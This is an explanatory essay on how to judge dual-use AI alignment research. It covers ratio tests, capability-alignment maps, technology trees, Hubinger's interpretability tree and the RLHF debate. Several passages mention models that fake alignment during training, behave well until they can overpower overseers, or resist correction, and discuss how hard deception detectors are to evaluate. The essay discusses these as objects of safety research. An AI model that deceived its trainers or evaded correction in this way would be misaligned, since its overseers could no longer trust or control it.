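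On a curved path, a project that fails the ratio test can still be the right one. If unaligned AGI is 100 units of capability research away, aligned AGI is 120 units of alignment research away, and the two kinds of research advance one for one, alignment research finishes 20 units too late. A group could build a testbed that advances capabilities by 10 units and raises later alignment research to 1.5 units per unit of capability research. The testbed's ratio is zero because it contributes nothing to alignment by itself, but alignment research can then advance 135 units during the remaining 90 units of capability research, more than the 120 required.

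The axes may also be linked. Kristoffersson and Shovelain imagine a society that stops developing general AGI capability and works only on alignment, which would move the path straight down. They note that this assumes progress on the two axes can be separated. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes an argument for racing that challenges this assumption, which is that alignment researchers can use frontier AI systems both to do research and as objects of study, so slowing frontier AI might slow alignment too.

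A simple equation shows what this dispute turns on. Suppose the world does $a$ units of alignment research a year regardless of capability progress, plus $b$ units for every unit of capability research. Then

$$F' = a + bG', \qquad \frac{F'}{G'} = b + \frac{a}{G'}.$$

If $a$ is zero, the speed of capability research doesn't affect the path's slope, so a slowdown only delays the outcome. The larger $a$ is, the more a slowdown steepens the path. Suppose $b$ is 0.8 and the starting point is the same, 100 and 120 units away, so the slope has to exceed 1.2 for aligned AGI to come first. With $a=5$ and 20 units of capability research a year, the slope is 1.05 and unaligned AGI comes first. Halving capability research raises the slope to 1.3, and aligned AGI comes first. With $a=1$, the same slowdown raises the slope only from 0.85 to 0.9, well short of 1.2.

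### What to measure distance in

Kristoffersson and Shovelain leave the unit of distance open. They list work hours, bits of information, computing time, calendar time and probability as candidates, and suggest using several together. Switching from hours to days makes no difference, because it rescales the path and the line to the corner equally. The choice matters when two measures aren't proportional. Suppose alignment requires ten more insights, and a project supplies an easy one that accounts for 1 percent of the remaining work hours. If the project also completes 5 percent of the remaining capability research by either measure, it passes the ratio test when we count insights and fails when we count hours.

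Work hours are a suitable unit of distance for a funder, since they are roughly what money buys. They become hard to interpret once AI systems do much of the work, or when tasks have to happen in sequence. Bits of information would measure what researchers still have to find out, however long it takes them, but nobody knows how to count the bits in a theory that doesn't exist yet. Computing time is more promising for capabilities. Kristoffersson and Shovelain suggest estimating the distance to AGI from the computing power it would need, but more computing may not supply a missing idea in alignment.

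Forecasters can easily answer questions about calendar time, but their answers combine how far the world is from AGI with how fast it is getting there. If governments doubled research budgets tomorrow, AGI would be fewer years away even though no one had discovered anything new yet.

Probability is the most awkward measure of distance, because anyone who could place the world on the map would already know the probabilities the map is supposed to help them find. One could define the distance to an outcome with probability $p$ as $-\log_2 p$, so that a 50 percent chance is one unit away and a 25 percent chance is two. If exactly one of the two outcomes has to happen, each coordinate determines the other, and all possible positions lie on a single curve.

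### A random walk, and how long it takes

Because nobody knows exactly where the world is or where it is heading, Kristoffersson and Shovelain replace the point on the map with a probability distribution. One can picture the map divided into cells, with a table called a transition matrix giving the probability of moving from each cell to every other cell in one step. Applying the matrix repeatedly spreads the distribution out and carries it towards the edges, like a random walk with drift. Probability that crosses an edge stays beyond it, and the total beyond each edge is the probability of the corresponding outcome.

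In a very small version of the model, each step takes the world one unit closer to either unaligned AGI or aligned AGI, with equal probability. If unaligned AGI is two steps away and aligned AGI is three, aligned AGI comes first only if at least three of the first four steps are towards it. The probability of this is 5 in 16. The table compares two interventions from this starting point and from one ten times as far from both outcomes.

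| Steps to unaligned and aligned AGI | No intervention | One alignment step completed at once | Alignment steps 60 percent likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 31 percent | 50 percent | 48 percent |
| 20 and 30 | 8 percent | 10 percent | 49 percent |

A single discovery is worth about as much as a lasting change of direction when the world is close to a good or bad outcome. If the outcome is still far off, the discovery is worth very little and the change of direction is worth even more. Someone who thinks AGI is a long way off therefore has more reason to invest in whatever makes all later alignment research more productive, such as training researchers.

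None of these probabilities depends on how long a step takes. Kristoffersson and Shovelain stress that the same distance on the map can take different amounts of time to travel. The world might move quickly when someone has an important insight and then barely move for years. They would estimate speed separately, using expert surveys, trend extrapolation or simulation.

Ideally, these models would also let the shape of the path depend on its speed. Suppose slow and fast futures are equally likely, and aligned AGI comes first in 60 percent of the slow ones but only 10 percent of the fast ones. Overall, things go badly 65 percent of the time. A training programme that takes ten years to produce results can help only in the slow futures, where things go badly 40 percent of the time, so a planner who used the 65 percent average would overrate it.

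### An example with arrival dates

Calendar time has its faults as a measure of distance, but it makes uncertainty easy to calculate with. Suppose a forecaster expects unaligned AGI to become possible in 10 years, with a standard deviation of 3, and aligned AGI in 12 years, with a standard deviation of 4. Let both dates follow normal distributions and be independent. The gap between them is then also normal, with a mean of 2 years and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{3^2+4^2}=5$. Aligned AGI comes first if the gap is negative:

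$$P = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{2}{5}\right) \approx 0.34,$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. A forecast of two single dates would have aligned AGI arriving two years too late. With the uncertainty included, it has about a one in three chance of arriving in time.

If a project brings unaligned AGI forward by one year and aligned AGI forward by two, the average gap shrinks to one year and the probability rises to $\Phi(-0.2)$, or about 42 percent. A project that brought both forward by one year would leave the probability at 34 percent. Under the ratio rule, that second project would be harmful, because one to one is less than 12 to 10. The gap is the better guide here because the uncertainty is about the dates themselves, as discussed in the previous section.

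The assumption that the dates are independent is doubtful, because faster chips or AI systems that do research would probably bring both forward. If the correlation between the dates is $\rho$, the standard deviation of the gap falls to $\sqrt{25-24\rho}$.

| Correlation between the dates | Aligned AGI first, without the project | With the project |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34 percent | 42 percent |
| 0.5 | 29 percent | 39 percent |
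| 0.9 | 14 percent | 29 percent |

Correlation between the dates lowers the starting probability that aligned AGI comes first, because aligned AGI is behind on average and the gap between the dates varies less. But it makes the project more valuable, because one year is a larger part of that smaller spread. Leaky projects do more damage for the same reason. A project that brings unaligned AGI forward by two years and aligned AGI by only one lowers the probability from 34 to 27 percent if the dates are independent, and from 29 to 20 percent if the correlation is 0.5.

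The example also helps locate disagreements. Suppose another forecaster accepts everything about the project but thinks the average gap is 10 years, with the same standard deviation of 5. This forecaster would give aligned AGI only a 2 percent chance of coming first, and the project would add about one percentage point instead of eight. The two forecasters could argue at length about the project's quality without noticing that they actually disagree about the world's position. Kristoffersson and Shovelain describe a similar case, with two starting points and one intervention. From the nearer starting point, the world reaches unaligned AGI before the intervention has time to change its path much.

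The argument over whether alignment is nearly solved is mostly about the world's current position, and the one over whether AI systems will speed up alignment research as much as capabilities research is about its direction. People who agree on both may still disagree about what a particular project would do, but they could at least look at how similar projects turned out.

### Problems with the axes and the edges

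Nobody has measured the world's position on such a map. Kristoffersson and Shovelain acknowledged that they didn't know where the world was, which way it was moving or how fast. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines a gap between what AI can do and what people can control, but cautions that scoring capability, autonomy and similar properties from 0 to 1 would not give researchers a shared empirical scale. For now, the map is more useful for comparing people's views than for deciding whether a given project should go ahead.

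The edges are also hard to place. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that no single threshold separates AGI from other AI, because generality depends on which tasks one considers and what resources the system has. Users of the map can avoid this problem by defining the edge themselves, for instance as the point where a system can stop people from correcting it. But two people with different definitions will put the world at different distances from the edge even if they agree on all the facts.

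On the good side, the difficulty is whether safety lasts. In a model from *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), alignment is a quantity $\tau$ between 0 and 1 that human verification maintains and drift erodes. Writing $T$ for verification effort and $d$ for the strength of the drift,

$$\frac{d\tau}{dt} = T - \tau(T+d),$$

and alignment settles at $T/(T+d)$. With invented values of 0.3 for $T$ and 0.1 for $d$, it settles at 75 percent. If verification stops, it halves about every seven years. An aligned AGI of this kind isn't an absorbing state, because the world can leave it through neglect. Kristoffersson and Shovelain could answer that their stably good future requires a guarantee, which such a system doesn't provide. In that case, the distance to the good edge has to include the institutions that keep verification going, and it is longer than the distance to the first aligned AGI.

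The map cannot represent futures that are permanently mediocre. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) gives an example in which terrorists could use advanced biological weapons to kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1 percent to zero, but it would also make every later period 5 percent less valuable. If extinction is worth nothing, the world government gives 95 percent of the possible value, compared with an expected 99 percent without it. Someone who cared only about which edge the world reaches would still choose the world government. One could add an axis for each kind of lasting outcome and give each a value, but the map would soon lose the simplicity that makes it useful.

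Gradual decline is easier to represent. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts an overt AI takeover with a build-up of smaller harms that weaken economic and political structures until some event triggers an irreversible collapse. The map could show this build-up as a slow drift towards a bad edge, but the axis would have to measure society's resilience, and the amount of capability research left to do is a poor measure of that.

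In 2023, the commenter nathanhb instead pictured a narrow ridge with deadly drops on both sides that look like shortcuts to wealth and power. He expected AI to become dangerous within a few years whatever safety researchers did, and thought that selecting research that favours safety might distract from what mattered. In his picture, people have to walk close to the edge for a long way and be careful at every step, which takes governance as well as research. That seems right if dangerous systems are nearly here, but some research would still make each step safer.

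### Later maps

Kristoffersson and Shovelain hoped the model would become a cornerstone of Convergence's work. They planned versions for particular risks, better measurements and a software simulator. The group seems to have turned to other approaches instead. In *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research*, Mckernon (2023) built on Shovelain's ideas but weighed safety gains against capability gains entirely in words. In *AI Clarity*, Bullock, Katzke and colleagues (2024), including Kristoffersson, set out a research programme that tests strategies against a range of written scenarios. LessWrong's *Convergence Analysis (org)* page lists the group's posts up to April 2025. Many are reviews of AI regulation, and none has a title that refers to the state space.

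*Towards AI-45° Law* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) draws a similar map, with capability on one axis and safety on the other. It proposes that the two should ideally improve at the same rate, along a 45-degree line. Below that line, where capability is far ahead of safety, it places "red lines" that developers must not cross, with a "yellow line" as an early warning. The monograph *Physical AI* (2026) adopts the principle for systems that work in laboratories and power plants. It allows short-term fluctuations as long as neither capability nor safety stays ahead.

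The 45-degree line represents equal progress on capabilities and alignment, but its angle depends on the units used for each axis. Equal progress is also not enough if alignment has further to go.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) goes further than the 2020 model by giving equations for how capability and prevention affect each other. The two balance at one unstable point, and a curve through that point divides the map into a region where the world contains the danger and one where the danger grows out of control. This curve plays the same role as the straight line to the corner in the ratio model. With the parameters in the paper's example, a small departure from the balance point grows at a rate of 0.173, so it doubles about every four units of time. If the real dynamics were anything like this, a small push early could achieve as much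 as a very large one later.

### Causal diagrams and safety regulators

Convergence published two companion pieces in early 2020 on matters the map compresses. *Causal diagrams of the paths to existential catastrophe* (MichaelA, Shovelain and Kristoffersson, 2020) breaks the route to disaster into steps. Someone develops hazardous information, it spreads, someone uses it, a harmful event follows, civilisation collapses, and the collapse becomes permanent. Interventions can target any of these steps, from publication rules at the start to seed banks that would help survivors recover. The diagrams are not designed to capture slow catastrophes or feedback between steps.

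Some routes to a bad outcome skip the step in which a dangerous result spreads. Military scientists could release a pathogen they had made themselves, and rules against sharing the recipe would not prevent this. Likewise, an AI company could build a dangerous system from its own unpublished research. A research group deciding whether to withhold a result should therefore ask whether the danger depends on the result spreading.

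The diagrams can also show disagreements that an estimate of total risk hides. One researcher might think there is a 50 percent chance that someone develops a certain pathogen and a 2 percent chance that it then leads to catastrophe. Another might put both at 10 percent. Both estimate the total risk at 1 percent, but the first has more reason to work on preventing the pathogen's development and the second on limiting the damage.

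*Safety regulators* (Shovelain, 2020) is about the order in which people should start using new technologies. Shovelain calls any technology, resource or plan that changes the world a capacity. A safety regulator is a capacity that reduces the harm another one does, as insulation and fuses do for electricity. A capacity is "unlocked" once people can use it safely and beneficially. His rule is to use a capacity if it is unlocked, and otherwise to build a safety regulator first or choose something else. For example, people learned to control nuclear chain reactions before they put them to use.

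Under the rule, planners don't have to compare whole sequences of technologies, because each step only has to improve on the situation before it. Shovelain concedes that this excludes plans that do some harm at first and more good later, such as the testbed in the earlier example. A capacity can also become dangerous again when other technologies arrive, and it may be worth using a locked capacity if its safety regulator will be ready before any harm occurs. Still, unlike distance on the map, the rule distinguishes between two alignment results that move the world equally far down the vertical axis when only one of them makes the next AI system safe to use.

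## Technology trees: which discoveries depend on which

Shovelain's rule concerns the order in which people put technologies to use. Research also has an order, because many discoveries become possible only after others. A technology tree is a diagram of these dependencies, with arrows leading to each technology from its prerequisites. The term comes from strategy video games, in which players must research simple technologies to unlock advanced ones.

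The alignment researcher Charlie Steiner borrowed the idea in *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research* (2023). He said in a comment that he was largely reacting to Gooen and Shovelain's ratio and the two-axis map, which summarise decisions but didn't help him set out his reasoning. Someone who estimates that a project produces five units of alignment research per unit of capability research has already guessed who will use the results and what they will build. A commenter replied that the ratios come from an underlying causal structure, and that a tree can show part of it.

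### Steiner's game

Players start at the left of the tree and unlock technologies, and they work faster when they have stronger connections to the prerequisites. Some nodes further right represent superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than people), with aligned AI in yellow and unaligned AI in red. Once anyone unlocks a red or yellow node, the hastiest researchers start building it, so the aim is for humanity to unlock a yellow node first.

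This would be trivial if all the players had the same aim, but their aims differ. Some do pure research and want to unlock as many nodes as possible. Others want to unlock a green node, a profitable technology, themselves. Hasty players head for the nearest superintelligent AI of either colour. Even the players who want a yellow node find it hard to coordinate.

Steiner calls a technology good if getting it for free would improve the chances of reaching yellow first, and bad if it would reduce them. Whether a piece of research helps therefore depends on the state of the game and how the other players behave, as well as on the research itself.

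His advice depends on how strong a player is. A strong player should take the shortest path to a yellow node that doesn't pass too close to a red one. A weak player can't choose the path, so it should work out where the dominant approach to AI is heading and do research that will favour yellow nodes there.

### A small tree, worked through

Suppose that aligned and unaligned AGI both depend on a discovery P, which takes 10 units of research. Unaligned AGI takes another 20 units. Aligned AGI takes another 15, but researchers can do 6 of these before anyone discovers P. A careful group does 3 units of research a year, and its rivals do 5, all toward unaligned AGI.

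If the group helps with P, the two sides finish it in 1.25 years. The dates of unaligned and aligned AGI are then

$$t_U = \frac{10}{8}+\frac{20}{5} = 5.25, \qquad t_A = \frac{10}{8}+\frac{15}{3} = 6.25,$$

so aligned AGI comes a year late. If the group does the 6 early units first, it finishes them in two years, just as its rivals finish P on their own. The dates become

$$t_U = 2+\frac{20}{5} = 6, \qquad t_A = 2+\frac{9}{3} = 5,$$

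and aligned AGI comes a year early.

Helping to discover P makes the group reach aligned AGI 15 months later than it could have, even though aligned AGI requires P. The rivals were going to discover P anyway, and the group's help saves them nine months but takes up time the group could have used to work ahead. The 2015 ratio test would still favor working on P. With 25 units of alignment research and 30 of capability research remaining, the test requires a ratio of alignment to capability research above 0.83, and P has a ratio of 1 because it counts equally towards both.

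Changing a single dependency can reverse the verdict on P, even if the amounts of research stay the same. The table applies Steiner's definition by comparing the dates if everyone is given P for free with the dates if they are not.

| Dependencies | Aligned and unaligned AGI, without the gift | With the gift | P is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tree | 5 and 6 years | 5 and 4 years | bad |
| All 15 units of alignment research need P | 6.25 and 5.25 years | 5 and 4 years | neutral |
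| Unaligned AGI needs a different 10-unit discovery, not P | 8.3 and 6 years | 5 and 6 years | good |

In the middle row the group has nothing useful to do before P, so it might as well help. In the last row its rivals have no use for P, so the group has to do all the work on P alone, and it wins only with the gift.

The groups doing the research matter as much as the dependencies between discoveries. In the original tree, a group that did 4 units a year could help with P and still win by three months, though it would win by more if it did the early units first.

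Whether a group publishes its discoveries can also affect who reaches AGI first. Suppose the group in the original tree has discovered P and nobody else knows. If it keeps the secret, it reaches aligned AGI in 5 years, a year before its rivals reach unaligned AGI. If it publishes, the rivals need only 4 years and the group loses. But publishing also brings money and prestige, which help a group do more research later. If publishing raised the group's output to 4 units a year, it would finish in 3.75 years and win narrowly. Publishing would give it a bigger lead than secrecy only if its output exceeded 5 units a year.

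Steiner thinks secrecy mainly helps players who are already strong and don't want competitors to reach a nearby red node first. He thinks most others shouldn't do research that would be dangerous to publish. He also expects hoarded secrets to lose their value quickly, as this one does after two years, when the rivals discover P themselves. A commenter warned that safety researchers who keep quiet may also hear less about where the field is going, and wrote that many people concerned about alignment had been caught off guard by early AI agents that others saw coming.

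### What people mean by "dual-use"

Outside alignment research, "dual-use" usually describes a technology that can itself serve good or bad ends, as nuclear technology can supply electricity or bombs. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, apply this meaning to alignment methods. The techniques developers use to make a chatbot refuse to explain bomb-making can also make it refuse to discuss political history. According to reports they cite, China's internet regulator requires developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must decline to answer, about half of which concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party.

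Alignment researchers often call work dual-use when it advances both alignment and capabilities, as *Dual-Useness is a Ratio* does. They tend to judge this by local measures, such as whether a technique makes current models better behaved and better at their tasks. A technique could do both and still have little effect on whether anyone aligns a superintelligent AI.

Steiner also calls a technology dual-use if it is an important prerequisite of both good and bad technologies in the tree.

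Research often fits one of these meanings but not another. For example, a better refusal technique is useful to censors, but their use of it brings AGI no closer. In the first two rows of the worked example's table, P is a prerequisite of both kinds of AGI, yet it is harmful in one row and neutral in the other. So even the tree-based meaning isn't enough to decide whether to do the research. One commenter thought the term was wrong because the real danger is any research that makes power-seeking AI more likely to escape control.

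Steiner uses the term mainly as a prompt to imagine whether other people would also want to use a piece of research, and how they could use it for purposes unrelated to alignment. Companies want a better way of giving AI systems the right goals for much the same reason that alignment researchers do, which is why they adopted reinforcement learning from human feedback. He finds this overlap somewhat reassuring, because a method good enough to make a bad AI feasible is presumably good enough to help build a good one. But such a method could also make larger models more profitable before anyone knows how to build them safely.

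Steiner is warier of research that serves as one step in a larger alignment plan. For example, a plan might require robustness, meaning that a system keeps working properly on unusual inputs. Someone else could use that robustness to extend AI to new kinds of tasks and ignore the rest of the plan. He worries less about making existing products 5 percent better than about helping to make entirely new capabilities possible.

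He doesn't conclude that researchers should avoid dual-use work. Doing nothing would make sense only if every path to a yellow node unlocked red ones much earlier, and even then it would gain only a few months. But he thinks researchers should sometimes turn down a project that looks safe and profitable locally. He expects machine learning researchers new to alignment to need more advice about caution, and regular LessWrong readers to need more advice about when to go ahead.

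### Does one researcher's work get lost in the crowd?

People often reply that a little spillover from alignment research can't matter because so many people work on capabilities. Steiner estimated that there were roughly 300,000 AI workers and 300 alignment researchers.

Steiner thinks the relevant group of researchers is smaller than this. He estimated that the 2022 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) had only about 50 papers on robustness in deep learning, so one good paper would be about a fiftieth of the subfield. Many of those papers dealt with present-day applications, whereas a researcher who takes AGI seriously will look for a kind of robustness that matters more both for aligning a superintelligent AI and for building one. Steiner guessed that this reduces the effective group to about ten.

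An additional researcher speeds up a result much more when few people are already working on it. Suppose the existing researchers would take a year to get the result, and the work divides perfectly. One more person would bring it forward by less than two minutes if there were already 300,000 researchers, by about a week if there were 50, and by about a month if there were ten.

Those figures are from 2022 and 2023, and the field has grown since. ICML accepted 1,233 papers in 2022, according to Paper Copilot's *ICML 2022 Venue Overview*, and 6,552 in 2026, according to ICML's *Fact Sheet* (2026). If robustness had kept its share, 50 papers would have become about 270.

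Safety research has grown even faster. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* reports that safety's share of accepted papers at ICML and two other leading conferences rose from 0.3 percent in 2019 to 8.3 percent in 2026, based on classification by a language model. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a safety organisation or funder that the project tracked. In 2026, 150 of the 954 safety papers it could check had one. Many more researchers therefore work on alignment topics now than when Steiner wrote.

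The same data give some support to his step from 50 papers to ten. Across 23 conferences, the classifier found 298 safety papers on adversarial robustness (resistance to deliberate attacks), or about 13 per conference. But adversarial robustness is a narrower topic than robustness in general, and the classifier didn't assess whether a paper mattered for AGI.

Steiner also relied on the observation that most AI research isn't aimed at the distant future, which doesn't describe the largest AI companies well. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* includes a table of five of them. It lists dates that leaders of four of the companies have given for fully automated AI research or superintelligence, ranging from 2027 to 2035. Safety teams make up less than 5 percent of staff at each of the five. If these companies are already working on a topic, the effective crowd is probably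 far larger than ten. If they have neglected it, ten may still be about right.

The number of capabilities researchers also seems to be growing faster than the number of technical safety researchers. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, McAleese fits a growth rate of 21 percent a year to the number of people in technical safety. A commenter on the analysis estimated 30 to 40 percent a year for capabilities researchers.

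### A tree for interpretability

Steiner's tree is a toy example, but the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger had already drawn one for a real field, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, in *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (2022). He argues that unless developers can see how training changes a model's internal structure, they have to get that structure right on the first try, and he doubts that humanity can.

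The tree's eight levels form a rough grid, and the tools have to cover more from one column to the next. Tools for chosen parts of a model might explain what one group of neurons does. Tools for the whole model have to answer questions such as whether a certain fact is stored anywhere in it. Tools in the last column have to work on models that understand their training and go along with it to look aligned.

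| What the tools must do | Chosen parts of a model | A whole model that isn't deceptive | A whole model that is deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain a finished model | Level 1 | Level 4 | Included in level 7 |
| Explain how training produced it | Level 2 | Level 5 | Level 7 |
| Stay accurate when developers train against them | Level 3 | Level 6 | Level 8 |

Suppose a tool reports that a model cares about gold coins, and the developers train the model until the report changes. The model may have stopped caring about coins, or it may still care about them in a way the tool no longer detects. At the levels in the bottom row, developers can trust the new report.

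Hubinger expects each level to require the levels that lead to it. Explaining how a model changed during training requires understanding at least one snapshot of it, so level 2 requires level 1. He expects level 3 to require level 2, because developers would need to check whether each training step made the model easier to interpret or merely exploited a flaw in their tools.

At level 6, he would start to think that solving alignment is within reach. Tools at that level fail on deceptive models, but developers could use them before a model becomes deceptive, to find and train away something that deception depends on, such as planning far ahead. The plan fails if a model can become deceptive some other way. Levels 4 and 5 are less useful than they look, because developers who can't tell whether a model is deceptive don't know whether their tools work on it.

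He thought researchers would probably solve parts of several levels in different orders rather than follow the arrows neatly, and he encouraged them to start on level 4 before finishing the first three. In practice, an arrow often means that one kind of progress speeds up another. If the dependency is that loose, the careful group in the worked example could do more of its alignment research before P, but more slowly.

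In 2022 Hubinger saw meaningful progress on levels 1 and 2. At level 2, for example, researchers had found that language models change suddenly during training when they develop parts that complete repeated patterns. He described progress on level 3 as "essentially nonexistent".

It is hard to say exactly how far the field has progressed by 2026, partly because the levels were never all-or-nothing. Interpretability is now the largest safety topic at the three conferences covered in *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, with 657 papers since 2019. Work related to level 3 has also begun to attract attention. ICML (2026) gave an honourable mention to *The Obfuscation Atlas*, which maps where honesty emerges in one kind of reinforcement learning. The levels for deceptive models look much further off. In December 2025 researchers were still writing about how difficult it is to evaluate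 a deception detector, and the conference count includes only 34 papers on scheming and deception.

The tree also leaves out changes in AI models. Interpretability researchers might reach level 6 for a small image classifier and then have to redo much of the work for a large language model, or for whatever replaces it. They can lose a level when capability researchers change how models work, unlike players in a video game, who keep the technologies they unlock.

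### Later roadmaps

All eight of Hubinger's levels are desirable, so his tree can help someone choose what to work on next but not foresee what else the work might unlock. Foresight Institute's *Tech Tree for Secure Multipolar AI* has the same limitation because it contains no red nodes. It starts from five goals, including privacy-preserving collaboration and transparent AI. Each goal branches into the technical capabilities it requires, then into open problems and possible solutions, with the names of groups working on them. A funder could use it to find a bottleneck that nobody is tackling. One commenter asked what would stop an AGI from operating outside the planned system.

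Other recent overviews classify research without mapping dependencies. Arb Research also arranges its review as a tree, but the nodes are research agendas grouped by similar aims, methods or leaders. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) sorts safety research into risk assessment, development and control, and relates them in a Venn diagram. Neither would help a researcher decide whether P comes before unaligned AGI.

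*The Scientific Contribution Graph* (Jansen, 2026) is much larger and does record prerequisites. Jansen used a language model to extract 6 million contributions from 655,000 papers, mostly found through research on language technology, and to link them with 36 million prerequisites. When two stronger models checked a sample of the links, one marked 4 percent as wrong and the other 12 percent.

Jansen then tested whether AI models could predict prerequisites. Each model received a description of a new technology and a list of 100 earlier contributions, and had to rank the true prerequisites highest. A perfect ranking would score 1, and a random one scored 0.12. On papers published after the models' training data ended, the best model scored 0.48 and a model from about two years earlier scored 0.14.

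This is fast progress, but on an easier problem than the one in Steiner's game. The models were given the target and worked backwards, whereas a group deciding whether to work on P has to predict what others will do with it. The links also record what researchers built on, which isn't the same as what they needed. Even if rivals have used P in every system so far, they may be able to manage without it, and in the worked example that possibility separates a bad node from a good one. The graph could be more useful for checking old predictions, for example by tracing how much capability research grew out of alignment papers from five years ago.

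### When people disagree about the tree

Two researchers can agree on every arrow and still disagree about a node's colour. One commenter on Steiner's post pointed out that the colour depends on more than the balance of alignment and capabilities. If the hardware of 2023 was too weak for any AI to take over, arguably every node was yellow until better chips arrived. Another commenter thought the hardware was already dangerous and that only a sufficiently advanced algorithm was missing.

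A node's colour can also depend on who unlocks it first. *Safety isn't safety without a social model* argues that the effect of technical safety research depends on who receives the ideas and what they choose to do with them. Ball and Hackemann make the related point that alignment by itself only makes a system follow someone's intentions. A node might therefore be yellow if a responsible developer unlocks it and red if a dictator does.

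When asked whether his model could handle such disagreements, Steiner replied that he had no simple solution. He thought researchers should let other people's objections influence them, both as evidence and for social and practical reasons, but should sometimes go ahead anyway. Going ahead despite objections is risky when many groups can unlock the same node. Suppose a node is red and each of five groups has an independent 20 percent chance of mistaking it for yellow. The probability that at least one goes ahead is $1-0.8^5$, or about 67 percent. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 article. If only one group thinks a node is yellow, it should suspect that it is mistaken.

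The shape of the tree is also uncertain, which makes it hard to plan a long chain of research. Steiner recommends listing the part of the tree that a project is likely to affect and writing short stories about how people might use the results, as intended and otherwise. A group may also learn something about the tree halfway through a project, and he considers that a good reason not to publish.

Sometimes a group can choose well without knowing the shape of the tree. Suppose the careful group can't tell whether unaligned AGI depends on P, so either the first or the last row of the table could apply. If unaligned AGI depends on P, the group should do its 6 early units first. If it doesn't, the group has to do all 25 units itself, and the order doesn't affect when it finishes. Either way, it can start with the early units, which take two years, and watch during that time whether its rivals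 are working on P.

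## Sorting and measuring dual-use research: RLHF, interpretability and benchmarks

Using a ratio, a map or a technology tree requires judging how far a piece of research advances alignment and how far it advances capabilities. The fullest public argument about such a judgement concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method that alignment researchers helped to develop and chatbot companies then adopted.

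### The dispute over RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts with a language model that has learned to continue text. People compare pairs of its answers and pick the better one. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices, then adjust the first model so that its answers get high scores from the reward model. This lets them train a model towards goals that nobody can write down as a formula, such as being helpful or polite. OpenAI used RLHF to train ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022.

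Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, defends his work on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. He thinks the simplest plausible way to align an AI is to have people judge its actions and train it to produce actions they rate highly. He expected this to go wrong eventually, because people can't always tell whether an action is good, and a capable system might behave well only until it could overpower its overseers. But most researchers at the time thought training on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they weren't interested in how it might fail. Christiano wanted to get the basic version working so that people would start working on fixes. Some more ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, use the same components.

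His "wild" guess is that this work, together with early training of language models, put him among the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI, but not among the top ten. He thinks he sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent over the period and brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3 percent of four years is a little over four days.

He gives several reasons why the effect was small. Training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well as RLHF, so RLHF added little to revenue. Others would also have developed it anyway as it became more valuable. He also expects that holding back useful methods would lead people to underestimate AI for longer and then rush to catch up. Finally, he thinks most of the valuable safety work will happen once systems are close to being dangerous, so extra time before then is worth less.

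Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disagreed. He thought RLHF had removed an obstacle to selling language models, and that ChatGPT alone had done as much for capabilities as about $10 billion of investment. Christiano found this figure unreasonable until he learned that Habryka was comparing it with total AI investment of $200 billion to $500 billion in 2023, which made it an increase of 2 to 5 percent. Their disagreement then narrowed. Christiano guessed that releasing ChatGPT had brought AGI forward by one to four weeks, and Habryka guessed 8 to 16 weeks, partly because he thought the new money was aimed more directly at AGI than most AI spending.

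These estimates are for ChatGPT as a whole, and the two men disagreed much more about how much of its impact was due to RLHF. Habryka credited RLHF with at least half, or at least four to eight weeks. Christiano thought a chatbot trained on good example dialogues would have had a very similar effect, which would make RLHF's share close to zero.

Suppose again that an extra year before AGI raises the chance of a good outcome by one percentage point. Losing four to eight weeks then lowers that chance by 0.08 to 0.15 points, and losing four days lowers it by about 0.01. RLHF could easily have made up for either loss if it helped alignment much at all. But Habryka worried more that ChatGPT had drawn Google and Microsoft into a race, an effect that a count of weeks leaves out. He considered both companies less careful than the laboratories then in the lead, and he thought their involvement would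 make AI harder to regulate.

Two cases give some evidence about what RLHF added, but neither is conclusive because the training method wasn't the only difference. OpenAI trained one version of its GPT-3.5 model on answers that reviewers rated highly and a later version with RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested a real but modest improvement, though commenters pointed out that OpenAI might also have changed the training data. In February 2023, Microsoft released a chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, that behaved aggressively towards users. Microsoft had apparently trained it without RLHF, and Habryka took its failure as a sign that the alternatives didn't produce a product anyone could sell. Christiano replied that Microsoft had trained it badly, since it repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF did not.

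A commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* tried to judge Christiano's work without estimates. If others would have developed RLHF anyway, the work made no difference, and if they wouldn't have, it did harm by advancing capabilities. Christiano answered that doing something earlier is the main effect of most research, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits. That seems right, but the benefits also come mainly from having RLHF earlier. He concedes that most follow-up work on RLHF didn't succeed with the models of the time, so alignment researchers could have waited for someone else to develop the method and worked on other things in the meantime. He had expected techniques like debate to start working on much smaller models, and was off by a factor of about 100.

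Commercial value also affects who should pay for alignment research. In *Safeguarding the safeguards*, Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) advise governments and other public-interest funders to specifically support alignment work that reduces the risk of accidents or misuse. Companies already have reasons to fund work that makes products more useful, so public money spent on it is more likely to speed up research that would have happened anyway.

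### Whether to publish interpretability research

The commercial use of RLHF was fairly easy to foresee. The worry with interpretability is that a discovery about how models work will give someone an idea for a better model.

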